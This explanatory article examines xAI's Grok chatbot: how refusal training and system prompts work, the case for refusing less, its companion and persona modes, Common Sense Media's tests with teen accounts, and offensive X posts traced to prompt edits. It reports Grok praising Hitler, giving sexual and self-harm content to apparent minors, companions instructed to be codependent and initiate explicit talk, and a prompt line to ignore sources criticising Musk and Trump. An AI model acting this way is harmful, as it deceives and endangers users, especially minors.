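# Grok's permissive design and what independent tests found about its safety

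## Why xAI built a chatbot that refuses less

Grok is an AI chatbot made by xAI, a company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that has operated since the middle of 2026 as SpaceXAI and then as SpaceXSI. Like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, it answers typed questions. It also makes images and is built into X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk also owns. Most large developers teach their chatbots to decline some requests. From the start, xAI marketed Grok as a chatbot that declines fewer of them. Its launch announcement, *Announcing Grok* (2023), advertised answers to "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems".

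Whether refusing less makes Grok less safe than its rivals depends on which questions it answers and what safeguards apply between a user's message and its reply.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

People who ask which household cleaning products they shouldn't mix almost always want to avoid an accident, and the answer is printed on the back of the bleach bottle. But the same information would also help someone who asks how to make a poisonous gas at home, and the two questions can differ by only a few words.

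A language model starts out with no habit of refusing either request. In pre-training, developers have it predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and a model fresh from that stage will continue a cleaning tip or a recipe for gas about equally readily. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) explains that in supervised fine-tuning, engineers then train the model on sample prompts with ready-made answers. In reinforcement learning, they score the model's own answers and adjust it towards the ones that scored well. Engineers teach the model to refuse by including suitable examples and scores in these two stages. The sample answer to the cleaning question lists the dangerous pairs and explains why to keep them apart, while the sample answer to the request to make the gas is a short refusal. The developer's refusal policy,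 the written rules on what to decline, determines which requests the model is trained to answer and which it is trained to refuse.

The model then generalises from its examples, and much of the trouble starts at this step. It may decline every question containing the word "poison" if the examples include too few innocent ones, or answer them all if the examples include too few refusals. Models can also produce the examples. For Grok 4.6, the company had the previous model regenerate the fine-tuning examples and then removed problematic ones with automated checks, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). An older model's tendencies, good and bad, could presumably pass to its successor this way unless the checks catch them.

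The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A company running a homework site for young children could use it to tell the chatbot to refer any question about chemicals to a parent. The model would then give that reply to the cleaning question, even though it answers the question elsewhere. Developers can edit the prompt in minutes without retraining the model, so it is the obvious tool after an embarrassment. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI used the system prompt in July 2025, days after releasing Grok 4, to stop the model from searching for Musk's opinions before answering.

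An input filter is a classifier, a program separate from the model that scores each incoming message for danger. If the cleaning question scores above the threshold, the user gets a stock refusal and the model never receives the message. A developer can tighten or remove the filter without changing the model. Anthropic sells one model in two such versions. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the developers' own announcements, describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, but with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards and available only to verified organisations. A test of a consumer app measures the training, the prompt and the filter together, while a test through the interface for programmers may involve a different prompt or no filter, so two testers can get different but correct results from the same model.

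Users can try to get past these safeguards with a jailbreak, a prompt written for that purpose. For example, they might put the request for poisonous gas in a story about a chemist. A model that answers a plain request has failed an easier test, because the request was not disguised.

Every layer can make two kinds of error. It can let through a request that it should have stopped. The share of such requests that a model answers is its compliance rate, which should include hedged compliance, where the reply warns of the danger but still gives the recipe. A layer can also over-refuse, so that the parent who asked about bleach gets a lecture. An invented example shows why over-refusal is hard to avoid. Suppose 10 in 10,000 people who ask about household chemicals mean harm, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of everyone else. It stops 9 malicious people and about 100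 innocent ones. Lowering the threshold for blocking may catch the tenth, but it also blocks more innocent people. Better training or a better filter can reduce both errors at once, while moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

One rate is not enough to judge a model's refusals, because a model that refuses everything has a compliance rate of zero. Developers tend to publish whichever figure makes their model look better. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the model lets through 3.3% of risky cybersecurity prompts on the company's own benchmark. These are dual-use prompts, which ask for knowledge that helps both defenders and attackers. The company gave no figure for how often the model blocks legitimate security work, writing only that it rarely does. According to TecAdmin's account of Fable 5.2, Anthropic claims that the model blocks about 55% fewer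 legitimate requests than its predecessor, but this relative figure doesn't show how often either model blocks them.

### Musk's complaint and the case for it

Musk helped to found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He had become a critic of the company by the time ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. That December, he wrote in a Twitter reply to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "the danger of training AI to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly". ("Woke" is the American right's disparaging word for progressive politics.) In April 2023 he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI was training its model to lie, and that he would build an alternative called TruthGPT that would seek the truth above all and try to understand the universe. He also presented this as a safety plan, arguing that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy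 humans, because they are an interesting part of it. The company he announced in July 2023 was called xAI instead, but he kept the slogan. In Axios' *Scoop* on Grok 4.5, from July 2026, he still called his model "maximally truth-seeking" compared to its competitors.

In its launch text of November 2023, xAI presented Grok as a response to this complaint. It wrote that AI tools should be useful to people "of all backgrounds and political views", and that it wanted to empower its users, "subject to the law". It also said it would work towards reliable safeguards against "catastrophic forms of malicious use", and it listed resistance to adversarial prompts among its research interests, calling vulnerability to them a long-standing problem. xAI therefore never promised a chatbot that would answer anything, but it did not say where a spicy question becomes a catastrophic one. The scores it published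 at launch covered mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but not refusals.

There is a serious case for the aim that doesn't depend on Musk's politics. If trainers reward a chatbot for giving the acceptable answer when the evidence supports a different one, the immediate harm is a misleading paragraph about, say, a contested statistic. But training generalises, as the cleaning example showed, and a model that learns to shade its answers on sensitive subjects may start to do so on others. People who rely on an AI system to run equipment or write software need its reports to be true, especially those about its own work. Many safety researchers who don't describe the problem as "woke" AI want honest models for this reason.

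The case for refusing less is also political. A few companies now decide what many people may ask a chatbot, and if their judgments lean one way, people on the other side get a worse product and have no way to appeal. When Fortune (2023) asked ChatGPT what it would not discuss, its reply listed political bias or propaganda, conspiracy theories and "nonsensical content". A rule against discussing conspiracy theories would not help a reader who wants to learn why one is false. But this is weak evidence, because a chatbot generates descriptions of its own limits as it does any other text, so they may be wrong, and Fortune did not report testing whether ChatGPT would refuse questions on these topics.

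Musk also argued that the information chatbots refuse to give is already available. Around the launch, he posted a screenshot of Grok's reply to a request for instructions on making cocaine, and remarked that Grok's answers drew only on what an ordinary web search would also find. The strength of this defence depends on uplift, the technical term for what a model's answer adds to what a person could have found or done without it. Uplift is probably close to zero for much of what chatbots refuse. The defence is weaker when the hard part is choosing between conflicting recipes or working out why a step failed, because a patient expert can then add a great deal to what public documents provide.

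The argument about lying supports only part of the permissiveness that xAI marketed. A model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent has said nothing false. Dangerous instructions do the most damage when they are accurate, so a commitment to truth gives a developer no reason to provide them. The developer would have to argue separately that the instructions add little to what people can already do, or that adults should be free to read what they like.

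A model can also have a political slant that nobody deliberately trained into it. When xAI opened Grok to paying X subscribers in December 2023, users found that it gave progressive answers to political questions, and Musk blamed the internet text it had learned from. If he was right, leaving out "woke" training is not enough to make a model neutral. Someone also has to push its answers in another direction, which is the same sort of intervention he had objected to at OpenAI.

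Musk has also publicly called AI an existential threat since 2014, as Nolan recounted, and has campaigned for stricter regulation. In 2017 he said AI was a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", according to CryptoSlate's coverage of Grok's launch. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training more powerful models for six months. He was in Britain for a government summit on AI safety the week xAI announced Grok.

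The two positions are partly compatible. Someone may fear an AI that escapes human control and worry much less about people misusing an obedient one, and Musk's theory is that an honest model is the remedy for the first danger. But xAI had also accepted responsibility for the second, in its launch text and again in May 2024, when it joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to Nolan's summary, these included a promise to disclose models' capabilities and be open about risk assessments. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the report on abilities, tests and safeguards that developers usually publish with a new model. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. The argument for truth-seeking does not seem to justify leaving this information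 unpublished.

### Four meanings of "unfiltered"

Admirers and critics of Grok both call it unfiltered, and they are often talking about different things.

Musk's original complaint was about political opinion, specifically whether a chatbot will discuss contested subjects and whether its answers favor one side. The harm here is a slanted or false answer, which readers can dispute. Counting refusals is a poor way to detect this harm, since a model can answer every political question and be biased each time.

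A chatbot's tone has almost no bearing on which requests it refuses, since one that swears can still refuse to help with a bomb and a polite one can agree to. xAI gave Grok "a rebellious streak" and told people who hate humour not to use it, and it later added modes that swear and insult on request. A crude tone can still produce ugly results when the subject is politics, as when Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X in July 2025.

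The treatment of sexual content should depend mainly on consent and age, not on how explicit it is. Erotic writing about fictional adults, for adults who ask for it, is legal in many countries, and a company that restricts it is mostly making a choice about taste and brand. A sexual image of a real person who did not consent to it has a victim, as does any sexual image of a child.

Another category is help with serious harm, such as working malware, attack plans, or instructions for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The people who would be harmed by a wrong answer never opened the app or agreed to its tone or politics. Reports that Grok 4 answered plain requests of this kind fall into this category, as do nearly all the hard questions about dual-use knowledge and uplift.

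A developer can set the four separately, with different training examples, system prompt lines and filters. A chatbot can argue about immigration and swear but still refuse to discuss nerve agents, and a generous reader of the launch text would say that xAI promised this. In practice the four may loosen together, because a company in a hurry does little refusal training of any kind. Musk also blurred them by using his cocaine screenshot, which showed an answer about making an illegal drug, as an example of Grok's sense of humour.

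### The models and the company's names

Grok's behaviour has changed a good deal between versions, so a finding about one model may not hold for the next.

| Model | Date | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 3 November 2023 | Early beta for a limited number of US users |
| Grok-1.5 | March 2024 | |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Released without a model card |
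| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | Pitched at coding and office work more than at chat |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Longer training run than Grok 4.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | Larger base model; the company claims an "entirely new safeguard stack" |
| Grok 4.8 | In testing, November 2026 | No public release date |

xAI also released intermediate and cheaper versions, such as Grok 4.1 Fast. Grok 4.7 was still the newest general release at the end of November 2026. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reported that Musk had announced a limited rollout of Grok 4.8 on 10 November. On 29 November, *xAI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Big Hat Group, listed the model as still in beta testing.

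The company's name has changed twice over the same period. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, announced on 2 February 2026 that it had bought xAI (Fortune, 2026). xAI became SpaceXAI on 6 July, when the company announced the name in an X post reproduced by Gizmodo (2026). (Cybernews' *Musk renames SpaceXAI following Trump's “super intelligence” demand* dates this change to February, apparently conflating the purchase and the renaming.) In October, Musk renamed the company SpaceXSI after President Trump called for "super intelligence" to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The original name is still in ordinary use, and IBTimes UK and Big Hat Group were still writing "xAI" that November.

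## Fun, unhinged and companion modes

Grok's first permissive feature was a "fun" mode for jokes, which X subscribers could choose instead of the regular mode when they got the chatbot in December 2023. Over the next two years, xAI added voices that swear, flirt or rant, and then animated characters that play a user's girlfriend or foul-mouthed friend. Much of Grok's reputation for being unfiltered comes from these features, although they have little to do with weapons or malware.

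### From a joke setting to a cast of voices

Fun mode was probably harmless for the most part, but it did worse than regular mode when Jules Roscoe tested Grok for Vice that December. Roscoe asked about debunked conspiracy theories such as Pizzagate, the invented story that Democratic politicians ran a child-abuse ring from a Washington pizzeria. Regular mode identified the theories as false, while fun mode gave a "both sides" answer. Roscoe was only one reviewer asking a handful of questions, but the result suggests that a setting meant to change a chatbot's tone can also make its answers less accurate, perhaps because a model set to sound edgy imitates edgy writing, which is often wrong.

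xAI opened Grok to free users, with usage limits, on 6 December 2024, according to *Grok (chatbot)* on Kris Yotam's wiki. It later withdrew fun mode as a separate setting, though the exact date is unclear. By May 2025, xAI's *Consumer FAQs* (2025) described "fun" as a style users could request in their own words to make Grok joke like a "funny uncle who juggles at the dinner table".

The company's account of unhinged mode softened over the same months. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted an FAQ page on which xAI promised responses "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive". By May, xAI was comparing an unhinged Grok to an amateur stand-up comic who is "sometimes" all of those things. Offence, originally the aim of the feature, was now presented as a possible side effect of what the user asked for. xAI also told readers, "You direct the interaction with Grok", which is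 about as close as it comes to a published argument for these modes.

Grok's unhinged mode gained a voice version in late February 2025, soon after the release of Grok 3. Techzine reported that it cursed and belittled the user by default. The AI researcher Riley Goodside kept interrupting it to ask it to yell louder, and it eventually screamed for 30 seconds, insulted him and ended the call, according to TechRadar's *Grok 3’s voice mode is unhinged, and that’s the point*.

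The Decoder listed the other personalities, which all shared one voice. Storyteller, Meditation and Professor were tame, and Romantic was shy. Conspiracy talked about UFOs and Bigfoot, "Unlicensed Therapist" played a psychologist, "Grok Doc" played a doctor, and "Sexy" imitated a phone-sex operator. xAI labeled Sexy mode 18+, but its *Terms of Service* at the time let anyone aged 13 or over use Grok, with a parent's permission if they were under 18.

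One model can play all these characters because the developer can write a different system prompt for each. Grok's website exposed some of these prompts, as 404 Media documented in *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. The conspiracy character's prompt describes someone who spends a lot of time on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and sincerely believes theories that most people would call lunacy. The prompt ends with an instruction to "keep the human engaged" by asking follow-up questions. 404 Media also found prompts for the therapist and doctor characters.

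Building characters this way saves xAI from training a new model for each one. The drawback is that only a few paragraphs of text, plus whatever filters the app adds, may separate a children's storyteller from a phone-sex operator.

Conspiracy mode is also an odd product for a company that advertises a "maximally truth-seeking" AI. Users who pick it from a menu presumably know that it is an act, in which case xAI isn't deceiving them, but the mode is also available to people who already half believe that the government is watching them. The therapist mode has a similar problem, because the "unlicensed" in its name works as a joke and a disclaimer only for people who aren't looking for a therapist. eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator, later listed the personality as "therapist", either because xAI had dropped "unlicensed" from the name or because the regulator had shortened it.

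The conspiracy, unhinged, romantic, sexy and therapist modes were all live in January 2026, when the non-profit Common Sense Media finished testing them and an "argumentative" mode. It is less certain that all of them are still available in late 2026.

### Ani, Rudi and the relationship levels

On 14 July 2025, days after Grok had praised Hitler on X, Musk announced two animated companions. Ani is a flirtatious anime woman in a black corset, and Rudi is a cartoon red panda with a vulgar version called Bad Rudi. Engadget's *Grok's AI chatbot now includes companions for you to 'romance'* described them as a feature for paying subscribers, but DESIblitz reported that some free users already had access. Musk called the rollout a "soft launch" and promised to make the characters easier to switch on. Soon afterwards, The Independent's *Musk’s AI launches two animated ‘companions’* reported that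 all Grok users could opt in through the settings.

xAI's instructions for Ani went well beyond permitting erotic conversation. They described the character as "codependent" and told the model to "be explicit and initiate", as MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* reported. Social media posts that IBTimes UK collected added "extremely jealous" to the list. Bad Rudi, for its part, made references to school bombings and violence against children, according to MediaPost.

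A permissive chatbot supplies erotic writing only when an adult asks for it, but Ani's instructions were to "initiate" it. This is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that users direct the interaction, except in the limited sense that they chose to switch Ani on.

Users told DESIblitz that the character's adult mode opened only after they reached a certain relationship level. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), users raised the level by spending time talking to a companion and doing things it "likes". Keeping up a streak unlocked new clothing for the character. The app also sent push notifications inviting users to continue conversations, including sexual ones.

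Game designers use these devices to bring players back, and xAI also used them to control access to sexual material. A relationship level is a poor way to restrict such material because it depends on time and enthusiasm rather than age. A 14-year-old with more free time than an adult would probably unlock the material sooner. xAI could have put an age check at the same point.

In *I tried Grok's new companion feature*, a Tom's Guide reviewer thought the voices and the pace of conversation were among the most impressive attempts at a talking avatar so far. But the reviewer worried that Ani would agreeably encourage people to do stupid things, cut others out of their lives or believe that they were in love. The reviewer was predicting this from a short trial and had not observed it in users.

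*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that xAI released the companions as part of a push for more users and ignored internal warnings. In spring 2025, xAI had asked its human data team, the employees who shape Grok's responses, to sign a waiver accepting exposure to sexual and other disturbing content. The reporters relied on documents and half a dozen former employees, according to Knobloch's *Sexualized deepfakes from Grok possibly calculated*. Former employees can have grievances, and an account of Musk's motives is harder to verify than a waiver. But the waiver at least suggests that sexual content was a deliberate part of the plan months before Ani appeared.

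Like the voice modes, the companions were still available in January 2026. In its October 2026 consumer terms, the company still warned of "sexual situations" if users chose "certain features", so similar features probably remain, though the terms do not name them.

### What the company's rules allow

None of this broke xAI's rules for users. In its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), in force from January of that year, xAI said it aimed to "maximize your control". The policy let people use the service "as you see fit" within the law and some listed limits. It banned sexualizing children, making pornographic likenesses of people and developing weapons of mass destruction, but not crude language or erotic conversation with a fictional adult.

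The current version, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), took effect on 14 August 2026 and is considerably longer. The company removed the words "as you see fit" and explicitly banned jailbreaking and undressing real people in images, the latter after a scandal over that use of Grok. It still did not ban sexual or crude dialogue as such. On paper, xAI draws a sensible line that forbids sexual material with a victim and lets adults choose the rest.

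The age rules are a weak point in this arrangement. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), effective that April, required users to be at least 13, and anyone from 13 to 17 needed a parent or guardian to give permission and agree to the terms. The clause set no higher minimum age for companions or adult voice modes. In the same passage, xAI warned that some features might produce coarse language, sexual situations or violence, and urged parents to monitor their teenagers. It therefore relied on parents to keep minors away from this material.

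In July 2025, when Ani was already available, the app was still listed as 12+ in Apple's store and "Teen" in Google's (Euronews, 2025). Euronews also quoted a campaign group's warning that users could steer the character into sexual fantasies with child-like themes. When Euronews asked Grok about children, it replied that the adult version required age authentication. Testers later found that anyone could get past the app's age check by entering a different birth date.

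### The Common Sense Media review

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates films, games and technology for families, reviewed Grok by using it much as customers would. Its testers used the iOS app, the website and the @grok account on X, which replies publicly to people who tag it, from November 2025 to 22 January 2026. They had free and paid plans, and test accounts that represented users aged 13 to 17. In the app, some accounts gave a true age and others a false one. The testers tried text, voice, images, video and companions, each with Kids Mode, Grok's setting for younger users, switched on and off.

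The organisation rated the overall risk "Unacceptable". It also scored Grok against its eight principles for AI products, rating the risk "Unacceptable" on seven and "High" on the other, the use of personal data. Almost the only thing it praised was Grok's ability to keep track of a long conversation.

What a teenager could reach depended on the route:

| Route | Age check | What the account could use |
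|---|---|---|
| Website | None | Everything, including adult companions and the Sexy, Romantic and Conspiracy modes |
| App, false adult birth date | User's own statement | Everything |
| App, true age under 18 | User's own statement | Default chat, a story and a trivia voice mode, a companion called Good Rudi, and image generation for paying subscribers |

Testers also hinted that the user was a minor by mentioning teachers, homework and parents, and Grok carried on as before. Sometimes it asked whether the user was 18, and accepted a yes. These are the firmest findings in the review, because a single visit is enough to establish that a website doesn't ask for a birth date.

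xAI offered teenagers who gave their real age only one companion, Good Rudi, a friendly version of the red panda. Common Sense Media reported that in long conversations, Good Rudi began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and take part in erotic roleplay, even with Kids Mode on.

The organisation did not diagnose the cause, but there are at least two possibilities. A language model continues the text it is given. As a conversation grows, the developer's opening instructions make up a smaller share of that text, and each slightly bolder reply makes another more likely. That would explain a gradual drift in content, but it explains the borrowed voices less well. Those may come from an ordinary fault in the app that loaded the wrong character. xAI could fix such a fault quickly, whereas correcting drift would require better training or a separate filter on the companion's replies.

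Two less formal reports fit this finding. According to IBTimes UK, some users said in July 2025 that Ani stayed active in the app's kids mode, although the mode filtered Bad Rudi more strictly. *Are AI Platforms Safe for Kids?*, by the small non-profit Educate and Empower Kids, describes how two simple prompts made Good Rudi turn a story about two animals sexually explicit. None of the three reports is a controlled test, but different people found different failures in the children's setting.

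They disagree about images. Educate and Empower Kids thought that heavy monitoring of the image generator was the main thing Kids Mode got right, while Common Sense Media's testers obtained sexualized pictures with it switched on. They may have tried different prompts or different versions of the app, and neither group published enough to settle it. (Common Sense Media also covered the undressing of real people in photographs on X, which is a separate matter from the modes.)

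Kids Mode also failed in other ways. Grok told a joke about obese people when a tester asked for one from an account with a stated age of 14. In response to an ambiguous prompt, it described a sexual assault as "regret sex". Common Sense Media also reports that Grok gave explicit information on drug use and violence, both in Kids Mode and through the @grok account on X, where testers found looser rules than in the app.

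### Replies to users in distress

Common Sense Media's testers also played teenagers with mental health problems. When one described hearing voices, Grok replied with an elaborate story about government surveillance through "smart drywall" and did not suggest that the user talk to anyone. When another, on a 14-year-old's account, mentioned tiredness and trouble concentrating, Grok brought up ADHD, mania and anxiety. It also encouraged a severely restrictive diet combined with intense exercise, and gave calorie estimates. When a tester joked about self-harm, Grok sent a heart emoji and offered company at any hour, but did not ask whether the user was safe or mention a crisis line. It supplied information when asked about methods of self-harm. It responded appropriately only to the most explicit statements about self-harm.

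The choice of mode matters a great deal here, because a conspiracy character that answers a frightened person with a conspiracy is following its prompt. TechCrunch pointed out that the testers were using conspiracy mode when Grok called Shakespeare a code for the Illuminati, one of the review's stranger examples. But Robbie Torney, who heads the organisation's AI assessments, told TechCrunch that conspiratorial replies had also come up in the default mode and from Ani and Rudi. He thought the guardrails were "brittle" and suspected that the wilder modes made the supposedly safer ones riskier. That is plausible if the modes share a model and differ mainly in their instructions, although the review didn't test it.

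The right fix depends on which of these replies came from default chat. If most came from conspiracy mode, xAI could do a lot of good by keeping minors out of that mode and having the character step out of its role when a user seems ill. If default chat regularly produced similar replies, the problem lies in the underlying model's training, and removing characters from a menu won't solve it. The published examples aren't always labeled by mode.

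### What the review can't establish

Common Sense Media acknowledged that its accounts might not have captured every harmful output. It also did not use sophisticated jailbreaks that most teenagers couldn't manage. If anything, this makes the results more worrying, since an ordinary teenager could type the prompts that led to the failures.

A bigger limitation is that Common Sense Media did not report how many conversations its testers held or what share went wrong. If Good Rudi turned explicit in 1 of every 500 long conversations, testers who held 1,000 such conversations would have about an 86% chance of seeing it happen at least once. They could then truthfully write that the teen companion produces sexual content, but they could write the same sentence if it happened in half of such conversations. The published findings are compatible with either rate. Even the lower rate would be bad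 for a children's product with many users, but a parent or a regulator would want to know which it was.

Without rates, nobody can compare Grok fairly with other chatbots either. In Common Sense Media (2026), the press release for the review, Torney called Grok "among the worst we've seen". His organisation assesses many chatbots, so this is an informed impression, but it is still only an impression. To show that Grok handles a suicidal teenager worse than its rivals, testers would have to run the same scripted conversations with each product and score them the same way. Researchers have since run tests of this kind with simulated users in crisis.

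The review also doesn't isolate which part of the system failed. Testing the finished product is the right way to learn what a teenager would experience, but it reveals little about what xAI should fix. The findings may also mix versions, because xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, the month testing began. Since the test accounts belonged to fictional teenagers, they can't show how many real teenagers used the companions or how the companions affected them.

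### An adult's choice of software

These modes have a reasonable defence. Adults pay for horror films, pornography and comedians who insult them, and most people consider that their own business. Ani is a fictional adult, and no real performer is involved. Users had to switch the companions on, and Sexy mode carried an 18+ label. It isn't obvious that a competitor's refusal to write erotica makes its customers safer. Much of what shocked reviewers about Bad Rudi or unhinged mode is a matter of taste, and adults who ask a chatbot to swear at them have no grounds for complaint when it does.

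But this argument applies only to adults, so it depends on keeping minors out. xAI's website did not check users' ages.

xAI could answer that real age verification is intrusive. It usually means handing over an identity document or a face scan, which adults may reasonably not want to link to their erotic conversations, and determined teenagers get round it anyway. I'd grant this some weight if the only failure had been teenagers lying about their birthdays. It does nothing for the website, which didn't ask, and still less for the account that truthfully reported an age of 14 and got adult content from the one companion meant for it. No verification scheme was needed there. The company already had the right answer and served the wrong material.

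The defence is also weaker for the relationship levels than for the erotica, because choosing to read something explicit is a different decision from agreeing to notifications and rewards that make it harder to stop. Adults do accept streaks in games and language courses, though, and some lonely people may enjoy a character that appears to miss them. Common Sense Media found companions that acted possessively and compared themselves with the user's real friends. In Ani's case, at least, this was intended, because the reported instructions asked for codependence and jealousy. A lonely adult may be as easy to hook as a teenager, but the review concerned only teenagers and has no evidence either way.

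### Changes since the review

xAI does not appear to have answered the review in public, though it has changed some of the surroundings. During 2026 Musk limited the use of Grok on X to paying accounts, as Futurism's *Chopping Grok* reported. This probably put the account with the loosest rules out of reach of many teenagers, although Futurism suggested cost-cutting as one possible motive and reining in the chatbot as another.

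SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, added a sentence saying that the company applies safeguards meant to give minors age-appropriate experiences "as required by applicable law". This leaves open what the company does where the law requires nothing. The minimum age is still 13. People who log in through X now agree that the company may import their profile, including their date of birth, which was optional in April. The date of birth gives the company another indication of age, but it is self-reported, and the terms do not commit the company to using it to restrict adult features. The terms also don't cover Grok on X, where X's own terms apply.

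Nobody seems to have published a test of whether Good Rudi still drifts in the current app. A tester could find out in a few hours, using an account that truthfully gives the user's age as 14.

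## Offensive posts on X after changes to Grok's instructions

Users choose to open Grok's conspiracy mode, but people who tag @grok under a post on X get a public reply written under whatever instructions xAI has given the bot that day. In February, May and July 2025, xAI traced embarrassing replies to a few lines in those instructions. The incidents allow a before-and-after comparison of a system prompt's effects, although in July xAI was changing other things in the same week.

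*Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, counted more than 7.1 million posts asking Grok for a reply in the last seven days of August 2025. Grok replied to about 62% of requests over the three months studied, and half of its replies had 20 views or fewer after two days. An edit to its prompt can therefore affect millions of conversations within a week, and most of the bad replies the edit causes will probably go unnoticed.

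### February and May

In February, some users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and then asked to see its "thought process". They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed the instruction on a former OpenAI employee who he said hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture. He also said the company reverted the change as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk wasn't involved.

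When Grok refuses a question, the user knows that something is missing. Here Grok was supposed to answer as though the evidence against two men did not exist, which is close to what Musk had accused OpenAI of doing. Babuschkin made a good argument for openness in a since-deleted post: "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the rest of the post in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, where Babuschkin says that users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do. Users had found the February line by reading the prompt.

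In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim about the killing of white farmers, when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. One user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate, and Grok replied with a paragraph on farm attacks that didn't mention baseball. On 15 May, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. An employee had also changed the prompt without asking anyone in February, so xAI had known about this weakness for three months.

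The May posts are probably the clearest evidence of the three. Their subject was distinctive, and users who asked about unrelated things, such as a pitcher's salary, were not steering the bot towards South Africa. An instruction about South Africa in the system prompt is present even when the question is about baseball, and the model has to work out when it applies. In 404 Media's *Why did Grok start talking about white genocide?*, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech said that models can react unpredictably to such hidden instructions, especially when they conflict with others. He added that if this was the cause, xAI had not tested the change enough before deploying it.

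That same month, Grok told a user it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered around 6 million Jews, because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". The prompt that xAI published in May described Grok as "extremely skeptical", according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a report from The Verge. The similar wording suggests that the prompt may have contributed to the reply. A general instruction to be skeptical doesn't distinguish between a press release and one of the best-documented crimes in history, so the model has to do so itself. But nobody seems to have tested whether that line produced the reply. Grok blamed a "programming error", but that explanation is no more reliable than a chatbot's other descriptions of itself.

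### The July posts

Musk complained in June that Grok was "parroting legacy media". On 21 June he asked X users for "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true, to use in training Grok. Their replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had killed millions. The changes to Grok's prompt came two weeks later.

| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
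| 6 July, 7:01 pm | xAI adds new lines to its published prompt |
| 8 July, about 2 am | A code update gives the X bot a set of retired instructions, by xAI's later account |
| 8 July | Grok praises Hitler and calls itself "MechaHitler" |
| 8 July, about 6 pm | The update's 16 hours end, and Grok calls its earlier posts an "unacceptable error" |
| Late on 8 July | xAI deletes one of the lines it published on 6 July |
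| 9 July | xAI releases Grok 4 |
| 12 July | xAI apologises and names three other lines as the cause |
| 15 July | xAI restores an earlier prompt that allows "politically incorrect" answers |

*xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, another Verge report, quotes instructions added to Grok on 6 July. One was to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and another was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. The May version had already told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media (Fortune, 2025), so the new wording went further in the same direction.

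The worst exchanges on 8 July began when a troll account named Cindy Steinberg called children who died in a flood at a Christian camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok wrote that people with such surnames "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism". A user then asked which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", and Grok answered, "Adolf Hitler, no question". Asked why, it described rounding people up, stripping them of their rights and eliminating them in camps. Morrow and Eadicicco report in *Grok’s antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots* that it also produced graphic descriptions of rape.

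xAI paused Grok's replies that evening. It also said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", in a statement that Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reproduces. This sounds like a filter on the bot's output, though xAI gave no details.

### Which lines caused them

People first suspected that the "politically incorrect" line had caused the posts. *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”* reported that a Bluesky user had noticed xAI deleting that line while leaving the other recent changes in place. But in its apology, xAI blamed different text.

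According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that an update had unexpectedly added "deprecated" instructions, meaning old ones it no longer meant to use. xAI then ran ablations, experiments in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the fault disappears. It identified three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduced:

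- One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another said, "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The last told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging.

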